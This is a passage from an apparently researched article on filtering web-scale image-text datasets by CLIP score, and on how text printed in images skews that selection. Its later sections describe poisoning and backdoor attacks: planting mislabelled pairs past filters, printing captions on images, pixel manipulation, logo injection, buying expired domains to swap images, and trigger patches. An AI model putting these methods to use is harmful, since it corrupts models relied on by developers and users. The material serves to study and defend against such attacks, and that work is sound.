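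Testing the whole loop would require new training runs. CommonPool is large enough to divide into separate pools of 1.28 billion pairs, a size at which both filters made a clear difference in the sticky-note test. In one series, OpenAI CLIP would filter the first pool, a model trained on that selection would filter the second, and a model trained on the second selection would filter the third. In a parallel series, OpenAI CLIP would filter all three pools, so any difference between the series would come from retraining the filter. The effect could be small. In our invented example, retraining adds less than three points in the second generation and less than one more in the third. Each series would therefore have to be run several times to distinguish the effect from ordinary variation in training.

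## How other selection rules treat the same images

Two image-text pairs might have the same caption, "vintage wine". One shows a wine bottle with "vintage" on its label. The other shows only a white card with "vintage wine" printed on it. A model could learn what a wine bottle looks like from the first pair but not from the second.

An ordinary CLIP-score threshold would probably keep both pairs. Most images of single printed words score above LAION-2B's threshold, and the bottle's shape and label both match the caption. Some other selection rules are designed to separate the two pairs, and some ignore the writing.

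### Reading, masking and mirroring the text

The most direct rule is text match, the five-character test used by Radenovic and colleagues. Both of our pairs fail it because "vintage" alone has seven letters. The rule discards pairs that fail, regardless of whether the picture is also useful.

*T-MARS* proposes a filter of the same name, short for Text-Masking and Re-Scoring. A text detector locates the text without reading it, which takes about a tenth of the computation that reading it would. The program fills each area of text with the average colour of the surrounding pixels, then calculates the CLIP score between the masked image and the original caption. It discards the pairs with the lowest scores, and the new model trains on the unmasked versions of the rest. Our card becomes a blank white rectangle and should be discarded. The bottle loses its label but may still match "wine".

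The researchers applied both rules to the 500 LAION pairs they had sorted by hand.

| What matches the caption | Pairs | Kept by text match | Kept by T-MARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual content; no writing | 234 | 99% | 67% |
| Visual content; unrelated writing | 49 | 89% | 71% |
| Both visual content and writing | 96 | 22% | 48% |
| Writing alone | 103 | 8% | 8% |
| Nothing | 18 | 100% | 29% |

T-MARS removed 95 of the 103 pairs in which only the writing matched, and text match removed about as many. T-MARS kept more of the pairs like the wine bottle, 46 of 96 compared with 21 for text match. It still discarded about half of them, partly because the researchers had set it to discard half of all pairs. It also discarded 76 pictures that fitted their captions and had no writing to mask.

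Models trained on the T-MARS selection did better. From a pool of 64 million LAION-400M pairs, a ResNet-50 reached 26.3% accuracy on ImageNet without further filtering, 29.1% after text match and 32.5% after T-MARS. But we can't attribute the whole difference between the two rules to the bottle images that text match removes and T-MARS keeps, because text match removed only 13.6% of the pairs in these runs, while T-MARS removed 50%, including many whose captions described nothing in the image. A fairer test would apply text match first, then a CLIP-score cutoff that left the same number of pairs as T-MARS.

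Yu and colleagues scored mirrored images instead of detecting text, because CLIP has trouble reading mirrored words. They removed pairs with a mirrored score below 0.19. The card should fail this test, but the first pair has a good chance of passing because a mirrored wine bottle looks much the same as the original.

They also compared mirrored and ordinary scores by training models on the top 10%, 20% and so on of the pool as ranked by each. The mirrored score was clearly better when they kept 40% or less, and its lead was largest at 10% and 20%. Each point in the comparison comes from a single model, but we would expect this pattern if images containing their captions were concentrated among the highest ordinary scores.

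Other researchers have had less success with masking. Yu and colleagues list text masking and text recognition among the methods that did not work well for them, but give no figures. *Devil in the Number* (2023) tested a masked score on DataComp's smallest pool, of 12.8 million pairs. Keeping the top 30% gave an ImageNet accuracy of 4.8% with masking and 5.1% with the ordinary score, while keeping 40% gave 4.6% with masking and 4.4% without. These differences are small and point in opposite directions. T-MARS reports 6.4% on the same pool after keeping only 2.5 million pairs, so the details of masking and the cutoff seem to matter. Models at this scale have also probably not learned to read, which would remove one of the reasons for masking.

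### Why a threshold can help at first and hurt later

CLIP-score thresholds work on raw data. In DataComp's medium pool of 128 million pairs, Gadre and colleagues raised ImageNet accuracy from 17.6% to 27.3% by keeping the 30% of pairs with the highest scores. In smaller experiments on LAION-400M, whose pairs had already passed such a threshold, T-MARS found that keeping only the higher-scoring half lowered accuracy. With 64 million pairs, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 26.3% to 25.7%.

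That drop is small, but ResNet-50 also did worse at the other five pool sizes, from 2 million to 32 million pairs. ViT-B/32 did slightly worse in the three largest pools and slightly better in the three smallest. Tightening the threshold therefore helped very little, if at all.

Both results make sense if the first threshold mostly removes wrong captions and the second has few of those left to remove. Here is an example with invented numbers:

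| Kind of pair | Raw pool | After a threshold | Higher-scoring half of those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption fits nothing in the image | 600 | 30 | 5 |
| Picture fits the caption | 300 | 180 | 75 |
| Only the writing fits | 100 | 90 | 70 |
| Share with a fitting picture | 30% | 60% | 50% |

The first cut doubles the share of pairs whose picture fits the caption. The second cut lowers that share, because pairs that match only through text in the image have some of the highest scores.

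Stricter filtering also leaves fewer distinct pairs, so the model sees each one more often, but this probably caused little of the drop. Gadre and colleagues found that training on a random part of a pool made little difference unless the part was very small. T-MARS also kept half of the LAION pairs and trained for the same number of steps, yet its ResNet-50 reached 32.5%, almost 7 points more than the one trained on the higher-scoring half. The main difference between the two selections was whether the researchers had masked the text in the images before scoring. This is the best evidence that text in images worsens the ranking of pairs that have already passed a threshold.

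A threshold can be too strict even on a raw pool. Gadre and colleagues got the best results by keeping about 30% of the pairs. Their imitation of LAION-2B's filter, which was stricter, reached only 23.0% on the medium pool, although its language rule and different CLIP model may explain part of the gap.

### Choosing by picture or keyword

Curators can also select images by what they show, without checking whether the caption fits. Gadre and colleagues sorted images into 100,000 groups by their CLIP vectors and kept the groups closest to ImageNet's training images. They required captions to be in English and not too short, but set no CLIP-score threshold. This method reached 26.8% on the medium pool, almost as much as the score filter.

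ImageNet has a class for wine bottles, so the first pair would probably pass. The card is less likely to pass, but ImageNet also has classes for menus, websites and book jackets, and a page of lettering could end up in one of their groups. The rule would also keep the bottle if its caption were "free delivery on all orders". Adding the CLIP-score filter removes most such mismatches, and it raised accuracy to 29.7%. This combination was used to build DataComp-1B.

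Abbas and colleagues use image content to make a dataset more varied. They group images with DINOv2, a model trained on images without captions, and measure how spread out each group is and how far it lies from its neighbours. They keep fewer images from tight groups with close neighbours, and within each group they discard the most typical images first. DINOv2 probably represents plain cards with lettering similarly, so the rule might reduce their number, but some would remain. On the medium pool, Abbas and colleagues first removed near-duplicates and then the half with the lower CLIP scores. Their ImageNet accuracy was 33.4%, about the same as the 33.0% for T-MARS on that pool, but T-MARS had a higher average over all 38 tasks, at 36.1% against 34.5%.

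MetaCLIP, the dataset that imitates OpenAI's search-query method, selects by caption alone. It matches captions against a long list of keywords and limits how many pairs a common keyword can contribute. If two million captions contain "wine" and the limit is 20,000, each of those pairs has about a 1% chance of being selected for that word. The bottle and the card have the same chance because they have the same caption.

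This rule neither favours nor penalises images for containing writing. But it could change the share of pairs whose image contains the caption if those captions used different words from other captions. Pairs captioned with book titles that contain unusual names, for example, would compete with fewer other pairs for a place in the dataset.

*Demystifying CLIP Data* (2024), the paper on MetaCLIP, argues that starting without filters avoids their biases. One of its examples is a filter that removes captions containing digits, which would discard meaningless dates and serial numbers but also examples that help a model to read digits. But a model trained on such data may rely too much on writing, as the MetaCLIP model's result in the sticky-note test suggests.

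Yu and colleagues had to fix the opposite problem. Their selection method produced a model with 12.2% accuracy on two digit-recognition tests, barely better than guessing. They used BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about images, to search the full pool for pictures containing digits, and added 1.6 million of them. Accuracy on the digit tests rose to 30.4%, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 32.9% to 31.8%.

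### Learned filters

Fang and colleagues' data filtering networks are CLIP-type models trained specifically for filtering, but they still score each pair by the similarity between image and caption. If the clean pairs used to train such a network include images that show their own captions, it may learn to give similar images high scores too. Training the filter on photographs with careful descriptions should reduce this, but high accuracy from a model trained on the filtered dataset doesn't show how the filter scores images containing text.

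In *Filter Like You Test*, Shechter and Carmon (2025) train a model to score image-text pairs by how useful they are for training CLIP. The scoring model assigns a weight to each pair in a batch, and a CLIP model takes one training step on the weighted batch. They then test the CLIP model on ImageNet's training images, calculate how changing each weight would have affected its error, and use the result to train the scoring model to give more weight to pairs that lower the error.

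A filter of this kind could in principle distinguish the bottle from the card, because it uses the full image and caption vectors from OpenAI's ViT-B/32 instead of only the cosine between them. Those vectors contain information about both objects and lettering. If cards don't help the CLIP model to recognise photographs, the filter could learn to give them little weight. It might also discard images of writing that would be useful for other tasks, because usefulness is measured on ImageNet.

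By itself, this filter reached 31.6% on DataComp's medium pool. Shechter and Carmon then trained a second model to combine twelve scores from different methods, and filtering with the combined score reached 35.9%. The model gave a weight of 0.80 to their reproduction of a data filtering network, but only 0.08 and 0.21 to the CLIP scores from OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14. The CLIP scores were still useful despite their low weights. The other scores contain much of the same information, and leaving out any of the twelve made the result worse.

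The 40.1% result also depended on changing how often the model saw each pair. The highest-scoring pairs could appear up to 56 times, with a penalty after each selection to keep them from dominating the dataset. More than four points of the final result came from this repetition rather than from better scores.

### Replacing the captions

Curators can also keep an image and replace its caption. Nguyen, Gadre and colleagues, in *Improving multimodal datasets with image captioning* (2023), used BLIP-2 to write new captions for DataComp images. Training on the whole medium pool with these captions gave 28.1% accuracy on ImageNet, slightly more than training on the best 30% of pairs with their original captions.

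Their best method kept the original captions for the top 30% and used new ones for the rest, as long as the new pairs also passed the CLIP-score threshold. It beat the DataComp team's best selection by about two points on ImageNet and four points on average over the 38 tasks. The gain on ImageNet shrank in larger pools.

This mixed method would leave both of our pairs unchanged, because it rewrites captions only for images that failed the threshold. Rewriting all the captions might change the bottle's caption to "a bottle of wine on a table". The card's new caption could repeat the printed words and so create another rendered-caption pair, especially since BLIP-2 was trained on LAION-400M images.

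### Results on the same pool

The DataComp benchmark fixes the model and the amount of training, so we can compare most of these methods on its medium pool.

| Selection method | Distinct pairs kept | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 128 million | 17.6% |
| Imitation of LAION-2B's filter | 13 million | 23.0% |
| Resemblance to ImageNet images | 29 million | 26.8% |
| Top 30% by CLIP score | 38 million | 27.3% |
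| Text match | 34 million | 29.4% |
| Resemblance to ImageNet images, and CLIP score | 14 million | 29.7% |
| Mirrored score with other steps, before adding digits | 22 million | 32.9% |
| T-MARS | 25 million | 33.0% |
| Varied image groups, and CLIP score | 19 million | 33.4% |
| Twelve combined scores with repetition | 26 million | 40.1% |

The table doesn't rank the methods by how well they handle text in images. Text match alone would leave far more than 34 million pairs, so the researchers almost certainly applied it after the CLIP-score filter. In that case, removing about four million pairs raised accuracy by 2.1 points. T-MARS gained 5.7 points over the CLIP-score filter. The 6.5-point gain in its abstract comes from combining T-MARS with another filter that targets mislabelled pairs.

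Several of the best results also depend on knowing which tasks the models will be tested on. Yu and colleagues favoured images similar to the training sets of 22 DataComp tasks, and Shechter and Carmon trained their filter on ImageNet. T-MARS used no images from these datasets. Some teams could download only about 120 million of the 128 million pairs, which puts them at a slight disadvantage.

### A LAION subset without detected writing

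Lin and colleagues removed every image from LAION-2B in which DeepSolo detected writing. Their subset would contain neither the bottle nor the card, unless DeepSolo missed the text on them. They also filtered by CLIP score and visual appeal and removed duplicates, which left about 107 million pairs.

The model trained on this subset reached 52.6% on ImageNet, about 11 points below OpenAI CLIP and 14 below OpenCLIP. Its average over the 38 DataComp tasks was 44.3%, compared with 52.5% for OpenAI CLIP and 56.5% for OpenCLIP. But OpenAI CLIP trained on almost four times as many pairs, and OpenCLIP on about twenty times as many, so these gaps don't measure how much removing writing hurts performance.

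The subset was small mainly because the other steps discarded 88% of the about 901 million images in which DeepSolo had found no text. To isolate the effect of writing, we would need a second model trained on 107 million pairs that had passed those other steps with their writing left in.

A dataset of this size can produce a much better model. Abbas and colleagues started from LAION pairs that had already passed through text match and Radenovic and colleagues' caption filters, and reduced them to 112 million. Their ViT-B/32 reached over 64% on ImageNet, slightly more than the 63% they report for the model trained on all of LAION-400M. The comparison with Lin and colleagues' 52.6% is also confounded, because Abbas and colleagues selected for variety and removed only text that matched the caption, not all writing. Still, it shows that LAION data without rendered captions can produce a model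 that scores above 52.6%.

### What curators use now

Wu, Tan and colleagues, in *Mixture-of-Scores* (2025), describe CLIP as the most commonly used scoring model in research on image-text data, followed by BLIP, BLIP-2 and EVA-CLIP, a later family of CLIP models. They used several versions of each to score CC3M, a collection of about three million web images with captions. When each model discarded up to half of the pairs, almost no pair was discarded by all of them. Requiring all the models to agree makes the overlap look especially small, but the rankings of individual pairs also differed widely from one model to another.

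Data selected by CLIP-type scoring models did better on ImageNet, while data selected by BLIP-type models did better at matching photographs with captions. Wu and colleagues found that averaging the models' scores, with more weight on those that agreed, worked better than using any single model. Averaging could reduce a bias towards images with writing if only one model had it, but not if most of them shared it.

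Studies from 2025 and 2026 have used data selected in different ways, including DataComp-1B, MetaCLIP and sets chosen with custom CLIP filters. Shechter and Carmon report that most methods in the DataComp competition keep the top 15–20% by some score, and that the best entries combine several.

These are research datasets, so we can't infer from them what the developers of commercial models do. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the makers of many image-text datasets don't fully disclose how they prepare the data. If a model was trained on such a dataset, we can't assume that a CLIP-score threshold increased the share of rendered-caption pairs, or that another rule removed them.

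The LAION findings apply most directly to models trained on LAION. They probably apply in part to models trained on DataComp-1B, whose images had to pass a CLIP-score filter but also resemble ImageNet images. The findings about what models learn from writing in images are still relevant to MetaCLIP, but its data was selected without a CLIP-score threshold that would favour such images.

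## Whether an attacker can secure a place in the dataset

Most studies of poisoned training data assume that the poisoned pairs are already in the dataset and examine their effects. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how an attacker could get them in. For a dataset like LAION's, the obvious route is to put an image and a caption on a web page and hope the dataset's makers collect them.

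Suppose the attacker wants to plant mislabelled poison, such as a photograph of a cat captioned "dog". The attacker can publish web pages, choose the images and their alt text, and use the public CLIP model to calculate each pair's score in advance. But the attacker can't choose which pages Common Crawl visits, change the filter or interfere with training.

### Five conditions for one pair

In a pipeline like LAION's, a pair reaches a model only if it meets five conditions:

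P(included) = P(crawled) × P(passes basic checks) × P(survives deduplication) × P(passes the CLIP score) × P(still downloadable)

Each probability after the first applies only to pairs that have met the earlier conditions.

The attacker has most control over the basic checks, such as those on caption length and file size. Deduplication matters mainly to someone who posts many copies of the same image-caption pair. LAION-400M's deduplication rule allowed copies from different web addresses, while methods that remove similar-looking images would leave far fewer.

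Many web images disappear before anyone trains on them. *Conceptual Captions* (CC3M) had about 3.3 million image-caption pairs in 2018, but *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) reports that only 2.3 million, or about 70%, were still available. An attacker can make their own images more likely to remain available by keeping the website that hosts them online.

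The chance of being crawled is the hardest to estimate or control. In *Nightshade*, a paper on poisoning image generators, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that people who post poisoned images don't know which sites a developer will collect. Wikipedia is an exception for text because its snapshots follow a predictable schedule, as Carlini and colleagues found.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Say that a pair has a 20% chance of being crawled, then a 95% chance of passing the basic checks, 90% of surviving deduplication, 10% of passing the CLIP score and 90% of remaining downloadable. Its chance of inclusion is

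0.20 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.10 × 0.90 ≈ 1.5%

If writing the caption in the image raised the chance of passing the CLIP-score filter from 10% to 90%, the pair's chance of entering the dataset would be 13.9%. That is nine times as high as before, but the pair would still be left out about 86% of the time. Even a guaranteed pass would raise the chance only to 15.4%, the product of the other four factors.

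Posting more pairs raises the expected number that enter the dataset, but if Common Crawl never visits a site, none of the pairs on it will get in. According to Carlini and colleagues, people also rarely download the largest datasets whole and often use smaller selections such as LAION-Aesthetics. A pair would then have to pass that selection too.

### A measured example from web text

Nobody seems to have measured all five factors for images, but *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar calculation for text. Its method, HalfLife, estimates how often text planted on web pages would reach a language model's training data. The paper considers an attacker who posts comments on other people's pages.

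The researchers found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages sampled from Common Crawl. They replaced the comments with short questions and answers in their own copies of such pages, not on the live web. Standard software for extracting a page's text kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

They then applied the filters used for an open training dataset. Rules about length, repetition and symbols kept 28.8% of the pages, a language filter kept 40.4% of those, and a quality filter kept 47.1% of what remained. Together the filters kept about 5.5%, so the overall estimate is

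0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

Together, the steps removed almost everything, though no single step made inclusion impossible. At this rate, an attacker who needed 250 poisoned documents in the dataset would have to try about 190,000 pages.

The 0.13% applies to a page chosen at random from the crawl. Once a comment is on a page, its chance of inclusion is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%. Both figures apply only if the page has been crawled and moderators have not deleted the comment first.

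Graf and colleagues also examined online advertisements, which would let an attacker place text on many sites at once. The page text that crawlers save doesn't include the text of these advertisements, so that factor is close to zero, which makes the whole product close to zero.

An attacker planting an image-text pair has some advantages over one planting comments. The attacker can use their own page, and LAION's scripts took captions directly from image tags, so there was no article text to extract. The attacker can also test a pair against the main quality filter, the CLIP score, before posting it. LAION kept about 10% of candidates, but once a pair's score is known, its chance of being kept is close to either 0 or 1. Resizing or recompression could still change the result for a pair near the threshold.

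### What the CLIP score catches

CLIP-score filtering removes many mislabelled pairs because their captions don't fit their images, although it wasn't designed as a security measure. To measure how well it catches such pairs, Shan and colleagues used a model that scores how closely a caption matches an image. They set the cutoff to wrongly flag 10% of clean LAION pairs.

They tested ordinary mislabelled poison and poison made with their own tool, Nightshade, which makes small changes to an image's pixels. An altered picture of a dog still looks like a dog to people and has a caption about dogs, but training on it leads an image generator to associate the word "dog" with something else, such as a cat. In the table, precision is the share of flagged pairs that were poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned pairs that the filter flagged.

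| Kind of poison | Precision | Recall | Poisoned pairs left out of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled | 91% | 89% | 33 |
| Nightshade | 63% | 47% | 159 |

The filter let through almost five times as many Nightshade pairs. Removing the ones it flagged reduced the attack's success rate by less than 4%. Shan and colleagues think that Nightshade's pixel changes have little effect on the features the scoring model uses, so the model responds mostly to the visible picture, which matches the caption.

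Recall is more informative than precision here, because precision depends on how common the poison is. If only one pair in 100,000 were poisoned, a filter with 89% recall that wrongly flagged 10% of clean pairs would flag more than 11,000 clean pairs for every poisoned pair it caught. This may be acceptable to a curator who plans to discard most of the pool anyway.

The divide is even sharper in *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which tested CLIP-score filtering against 19 poisoning attacks on models that handle images and text. The filter removed over 93% of the poisoned examples in six attacks, but at most 27% in the other thirteen. It removed none in two attacks that use plausible captions. It also removed about 4.5% of clean examples, so against several attacks it did little better than discarding examples at random.

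The filter removed an average of 36.5% of the poison across the 19 attacks, while Li and colleagues' own method removed 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean examples. Their method compares each example with its neighbours and looks for phrases that recur across unusual examples. But when the researchers varied the amount of poison in one attack, their method missed it at every rate they tested below 5%. Someone posting images on the open web would probably supply far less than 5% of a dataset.

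### Writing the caption on a mislabelled image

When an attacker plants an image with a false caption, the pair usually fails a CLIP-score threshold because nothing in the picture matches the caption. If the attacker also wrote the caption on the image, CLIP could match that text, and some of these pairs would probably pass, though no published experiment seems to have tested this directly.

The best evidence that an attacker could get an image into the dataset comes from Lin and colleagues' images of single words, whose average CLIP score was above LAION-2B's threshold of 0.28. In about a fifth of the hand-sorted LAION pairs, only the writing in the image matched the caption. These pairs were not attacks, but they show that a pair can get into LAION without a relevant picture.

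The photographs of objects with misleading sticky notes are more like mislabelled poison, and OpenAI's ViT-B/32 scored the word on the note above the object's name in 39% of them. But that test only compares two captions, so the word could score 0.25 against 0.24 for the object's name, and both would still fall below the threshold.

The rest of the picture could also keep the score down. A blank page with writing on it gives CLIP only the lettering to represent, while a photograph of a cat adds features that conflict with a caption about dogs. If a mislabelled pair scored 0.15 without writing in the image, the writing would have to add 0.13 to reach 0.28. That is at least twice the average effect of caption words in LAION images. Readable text added more than 0.22 in Yu and colleagues' mirrored examples, but they chose those examples for their large differences and used ViT-L/14.

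T-MARS trained models on images with unrelated captions printed on them to measure the effect on accuracy, not to see whether the images would pass a filter. A direct test would score the same mislabelled pairs with the caption printed on the image, with words unrelated to the caption in the same place, and with no text. Comparing the pass rates at a fixed threshold would show how much the matching words help. Researchers could run this test offline.

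If the inference is right, the attacker needs little technical knowledge beyond the fact that the filter responds to written words. But a person checking the dataset could easily notice the writing and see that the caption doesn't describe the picture. Filters that mask text, or remove text that matches the caption, would also undo much of the advantage.

### Other ways to influence a selection score

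An attacker can also raise an image's CLIP score without adding visible words. *FuseDream* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2021), which used CLIP to guide an image generator, found that tiny changes to an image's pixels greatly raised its score for a chosen text, though the image looked almost the same. Finding those changes involved calculating how each pixel affected the score, which requires full access to the model.

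The CLIP score is harder to manipulate when it is averaged over copies of the image with altered colours, positions and sizes, and with parts cut out. A pixel pattern that raises the original's score often fails on the copies. Averaging would probably do less against a written caption, since large lettering remains readable after most of these changes.

In *FoCLIP*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) used full access to a larger CLIP model to make one image score highly with the titles and artists of several famous artworks. They report an average increase of 42.7%. Converting such images to greyscale sharply lowered their scores, and a detector based on this drop was 91% accurate. We don't expect the detector to work as well on a caption in black lettering.

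An attacker doesn't always need full access to the target model. In *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (2023), Zhang, Jha and colleagues changed an image's pixels to move its vector towards that of a text they chose. Images they made using OpenCLIP models fooled ImageBind, a model that represents several kinds of data, every time in one classification test. ImageBind's image encoder started out as a CLIP encoder, which makes this result less surprising.

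The researchers also fooled Amazon's Titan model on 42% of their examples, though they could only send it inputs and observe the outputs. They measured success by classification rather than by a filter's threshold. But manipulated images could be closer to their target texts than genuinely matching inputs are, which suggests many would pass a threshold too.

An attacker can also start with a correctly labelled pair and add something that barely affects its score. In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) blended logos into existing images and left the captions unchanged, and the CLIP score changed by only 0.008 on average. A pair that starts at 0.30 would usually stay above 0.28, and they argue that an attacker could bypass the filter by starting with high-scoring images. The attacker needs some idea of the original score but no access to the model's internals.

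In the scenario Jang and colleagues studied, the attacker uploads a complete dataset for other people to use in fine-tuning, so the images did not go through a web crawl. When every image in one such dataset contained a logo, the resulting model put the logo in 45% of its images without being prompted to. When a quarter of the training images contained logos, the figure was 10.5%. Someone adding a few pages to a web-scale crawl could not get a logo into even a quarter of the images.

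If a filter ignores captions, an attacker can attach any caption to a suitable image without changing its chance of selection. *Curation Leaks* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026) studied one such filter, which selects images for their resemblance to a target set. DataComp-1B was filtered with both this kind of rule and a CLIP-score threshold, so a false caption would still have to match the image well enough to pass the threshold.

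The attacker in *Curation Leaks* wants to find out whether an image is in a private target set. The attacker plants pairs that the selection method should select only if that image is there, then checks whether the trained model shows signs of having learned their odd captions. To do this, the attacker must know the pool, the selection method and the images that might be in the target set. On one collection of satellite images, with a target set of 100, the attack identified up to 21.4% of the members while misidentifying 1% of non-members as members.

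Wahdany and colleagues also tested a method that estimates how much each pair would help a model learn the target task. It penalised false captions, but true captions with unrelated words added, such as "an image of an airplane and ratatouille", still scored high.

The clearest measurement of an attacker adapting to a filter comes from research on text data. In *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection*, Ren, Lou and colleagues (2026) studied suppliers who send examples to a buyer fine-tuning a language model. The buyer scores all the examples and keeps those with the highest scores. The researchers assume that a dishonest supplier has the scoring model or a close copy, and submits versions of harmful examples that score well.

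They measure how much the selection concentrates the poison:

enrichment = share of poison after selection / share of poison before selection

The enrichment equals the poison's pass rate divided by the pass rate of the whole pool. For examples that teach a model to refuse harmless requests, adapting them to one scoring method raised the enrichment from 1.21 to 6.07. But a scoring method that greatly favoured one kind of harmful example could completely reject another.

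The formula also limits how much LAION's filter could increase the share of poisoned pairs. The filter kept about 10% of the candidates, so pairs that were certain to pass could become at most about ten times as common as in the raw pool. If they made up 0.001% of the pool, they would make up about 0.01% of the filtered data. A stricter filter removes more ordinary pairs, so each poisoned pair that passes makes up a larger share of the result.

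Ren and colleagues propose keeping only examples that two dissimilar scoring methods both rank highly. In one test, this reduced the enrichment from 6.67 to zero. Two CLIP models would be a poor choice for catching written captions, because both may score the same words highly. Combining a CLIP score with a masked score would test the idea better.

| Approach | What the attacker needs to know about the filter | What the researchers measured |
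|---|---|---|
| Write the caption on a mislabelled image | That it rewards matching words | Nothing directly |
| Change an image's pixels | The model, similar models, or its outputs | CLIP scores and classifications |
| Add a logo to a correctly labelled image | Roughly how the original scores | Change in CLIP score |
| Put a false caption on a suitable image | The pool, the possible target images and the selection method | Whether the method selects the pair |
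| Adapt harmful text to a score | The scoring model or a close copy | Share of poison after selection |

### Replacing images after the filter

Carlini and colleagues describe an attack that avoids the CLIP filter. LAION's users download the images from the original sites, so if a site's domain name expires, someone else can buy it and serve different images at the old links. The researchers call this split-view poisoning because the dataset's makers and its users see different images at the same address.

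For our product, the original pair has already been crawled, checked and scored. The new owner only needs someone to download the replacement image without noticing the change. Writing the caption on the image would make no difference unless that person recalculated the CLIP score. The attacker can't change the captions in the published list, but can look for links whose captions suit the attack.

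At 2023 prices, an attacker could have gained control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, by buying expired domains for $60. Spending $1,000 would have given them control of at least 0.05%. LAION-2B had a smaller share of its images on expired domains, but $1,000 would still have given an attacker control of at least 0.01% of that dataset.

To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each one and recorded the requests, returning error messages instead of images. Even with strict rules for excluding other web traffic, they counted at least ten monthly downloads of LAION-400M and seven of LAION-2B.

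The researchers then tested the effect without poisoning anything on the web. They replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, about 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained an OpenCLIP model on that copy. They wanted the model to assign a chosen image to the wrong ImageNet class. This worked for 60% of the targets, even though they had left all the captions unchanged.

The 60% figure is uncertain because there were only ten target classes. If the attack succeeded in six of ten independent attempts, the 95% confidence interval is about 26% to 88%. In a second test, also with 1,000 replaced images, the researchers tried to make a safety filter classify a chosen image as sexually explicit or otherwise unsafe, and succeeded over 90% of the time.

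Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had already used this attack. In CC3M, they found one domain with a new owner and changed images, but it belonged to a company that served advertisements. They found no malicious changes in a sample of LAION-400M domains.

A dataset's makers can make the switch detectable by publishing a cryptographic hash of every image. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. The downloading program recalculates the hash and rejects the image if it doesn't match the published one.

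After the researchers warned the maintainers of ten datasets, six adopted the recommended checks, which rely on image hashes. The researchers also supplied the code for the most popular downloading program. However, three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no image hashes. There are published hashes of LAION-5B's links and captions, but they can't be used to detect whether an image has changed.

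Hash checks can also reject many harmless images, because websites often resize or recompress their files. By August 2022, about 183 million images in LAION-400M, or about 45% of the dataset, had CLIP vectors noticeably different from the originals. Slight differences in how the researchers processed the images may account for some of these. Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes, but an attacker can design a different image that produces the same hash.

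Even an exact hash protects an image only from the moment someone calculates it. COYO-700M, another large image-text dataset, took nearly a year to collect, and on its release day an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for under $1,000. If an attacker's mislabelled image with its caption written on it had entered through the ordinary crawl, the dataset's makers would have calculated the hash from that file, so the hash would match.

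## What a planted pair does to the trained model

Three planted pairs among three million can be enough to make a CLIP model misclassify a chosen picture. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) paired a randomly chosen picture with captions about something else, such as basketball. They added three of these pairs to CC3M and trained a CLIP model on it. In 40% of trials, the model assigned the picture to the wrong class they had chosen from ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

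Targeted poisoning changes the label the model gives to one picture, while a backdoor changes the label it gives to any picture that contains a trigger, a mark the attacker chooses. Carlini and Terzis used a chequered patch covering less than 1% of the image as their trigger. They pasted it onto 300 different images, all with captions about the same subject, and the attack succeeded about half the time.

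Three pairs are 0.0001% of a dataset of 3 million, and 300 pairs are 0.01%. None of the poisoned models was significantly less accurate on ordinary test images, so a standard benchmark would not reveal either attack.

### Counts and percentages

A larger dataset gives little protection against poisoning if the attack needs a fixed number of pairs rather than a fixed share of the data. Carlini and Terzis tested this by keeping 300 patched images and changing the number of clean pairs. The patch had about the same effect with 50,000 clean pairs as with 3 million. With only 75 patched images, the effect persisted up to a million clean pairs and then weakened.

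Targeted poisoning worked 20% of the time with 15 planted pairs in a dataset of 15 million. This was lower than the success rate with 3 planted pairs in 3 million, even though the proportion was the same. Each rate comes from 32 trained models, so the difference could be partly chance.

*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* repeated the patch attack on the 2.3 million CC3M pairs that were still online, and on the larger CC12M.

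| Attack | Training pairs | Planted pairs | Share | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One picture, Carlini and Terzis | 3 million | 3 | 0.0001% | 40% |
| One picture, Carlini and Terzis | 15 million | 15 | 0.0001% | 20% |
| Patch, Carlini and Terzis | 3 million | 300 | 0.01% | 50% |
| Patch, *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* | 2.3 million | about 230 | 0.01% | 100% |
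| Patch, *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* | CC12M | roughly 1,000 | 0.01% | 100% |

The jump from 50% to 100% on CC3M may come from different training settings or from the choice of "banana", a common word in CC3M captions, as the target. The image encoder also matters. The table's results are for ResNet-50, and the later study used ten times as many patched images to get a similar result with ViT-B/16.

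At a larger scale, the 1,000 replaced images in Carlini and colleagues' copy of LAION-400M made up only 0.00025% of the data. Research on language models suggests more clearly that the number of poisoned samples an attack needs stays roughly fixed as the dataset grows. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the larger models trained on far more clean text. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

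For LAION-2B, a share of 0.01% would be 232,000 pairs, while a fixed number might be a few hundred. The largest of these CLIP experiments used 400 million pairs, so they don't show which of the two rules holds at two billion.

Either way, the attacker has to get the pairs past the filter. In our earlier invented example, writing the caption in the image raised a pair's chance of entering the dataset from 1.5% to 13.9%. To get 300 pairs in, the attacker would need to post about 2,200 instead of 19,500. Adding the caption would therefore help the attacker unless it made each admitted pair less than about a ninth as effective.

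### Whether the written caption weakens the poison

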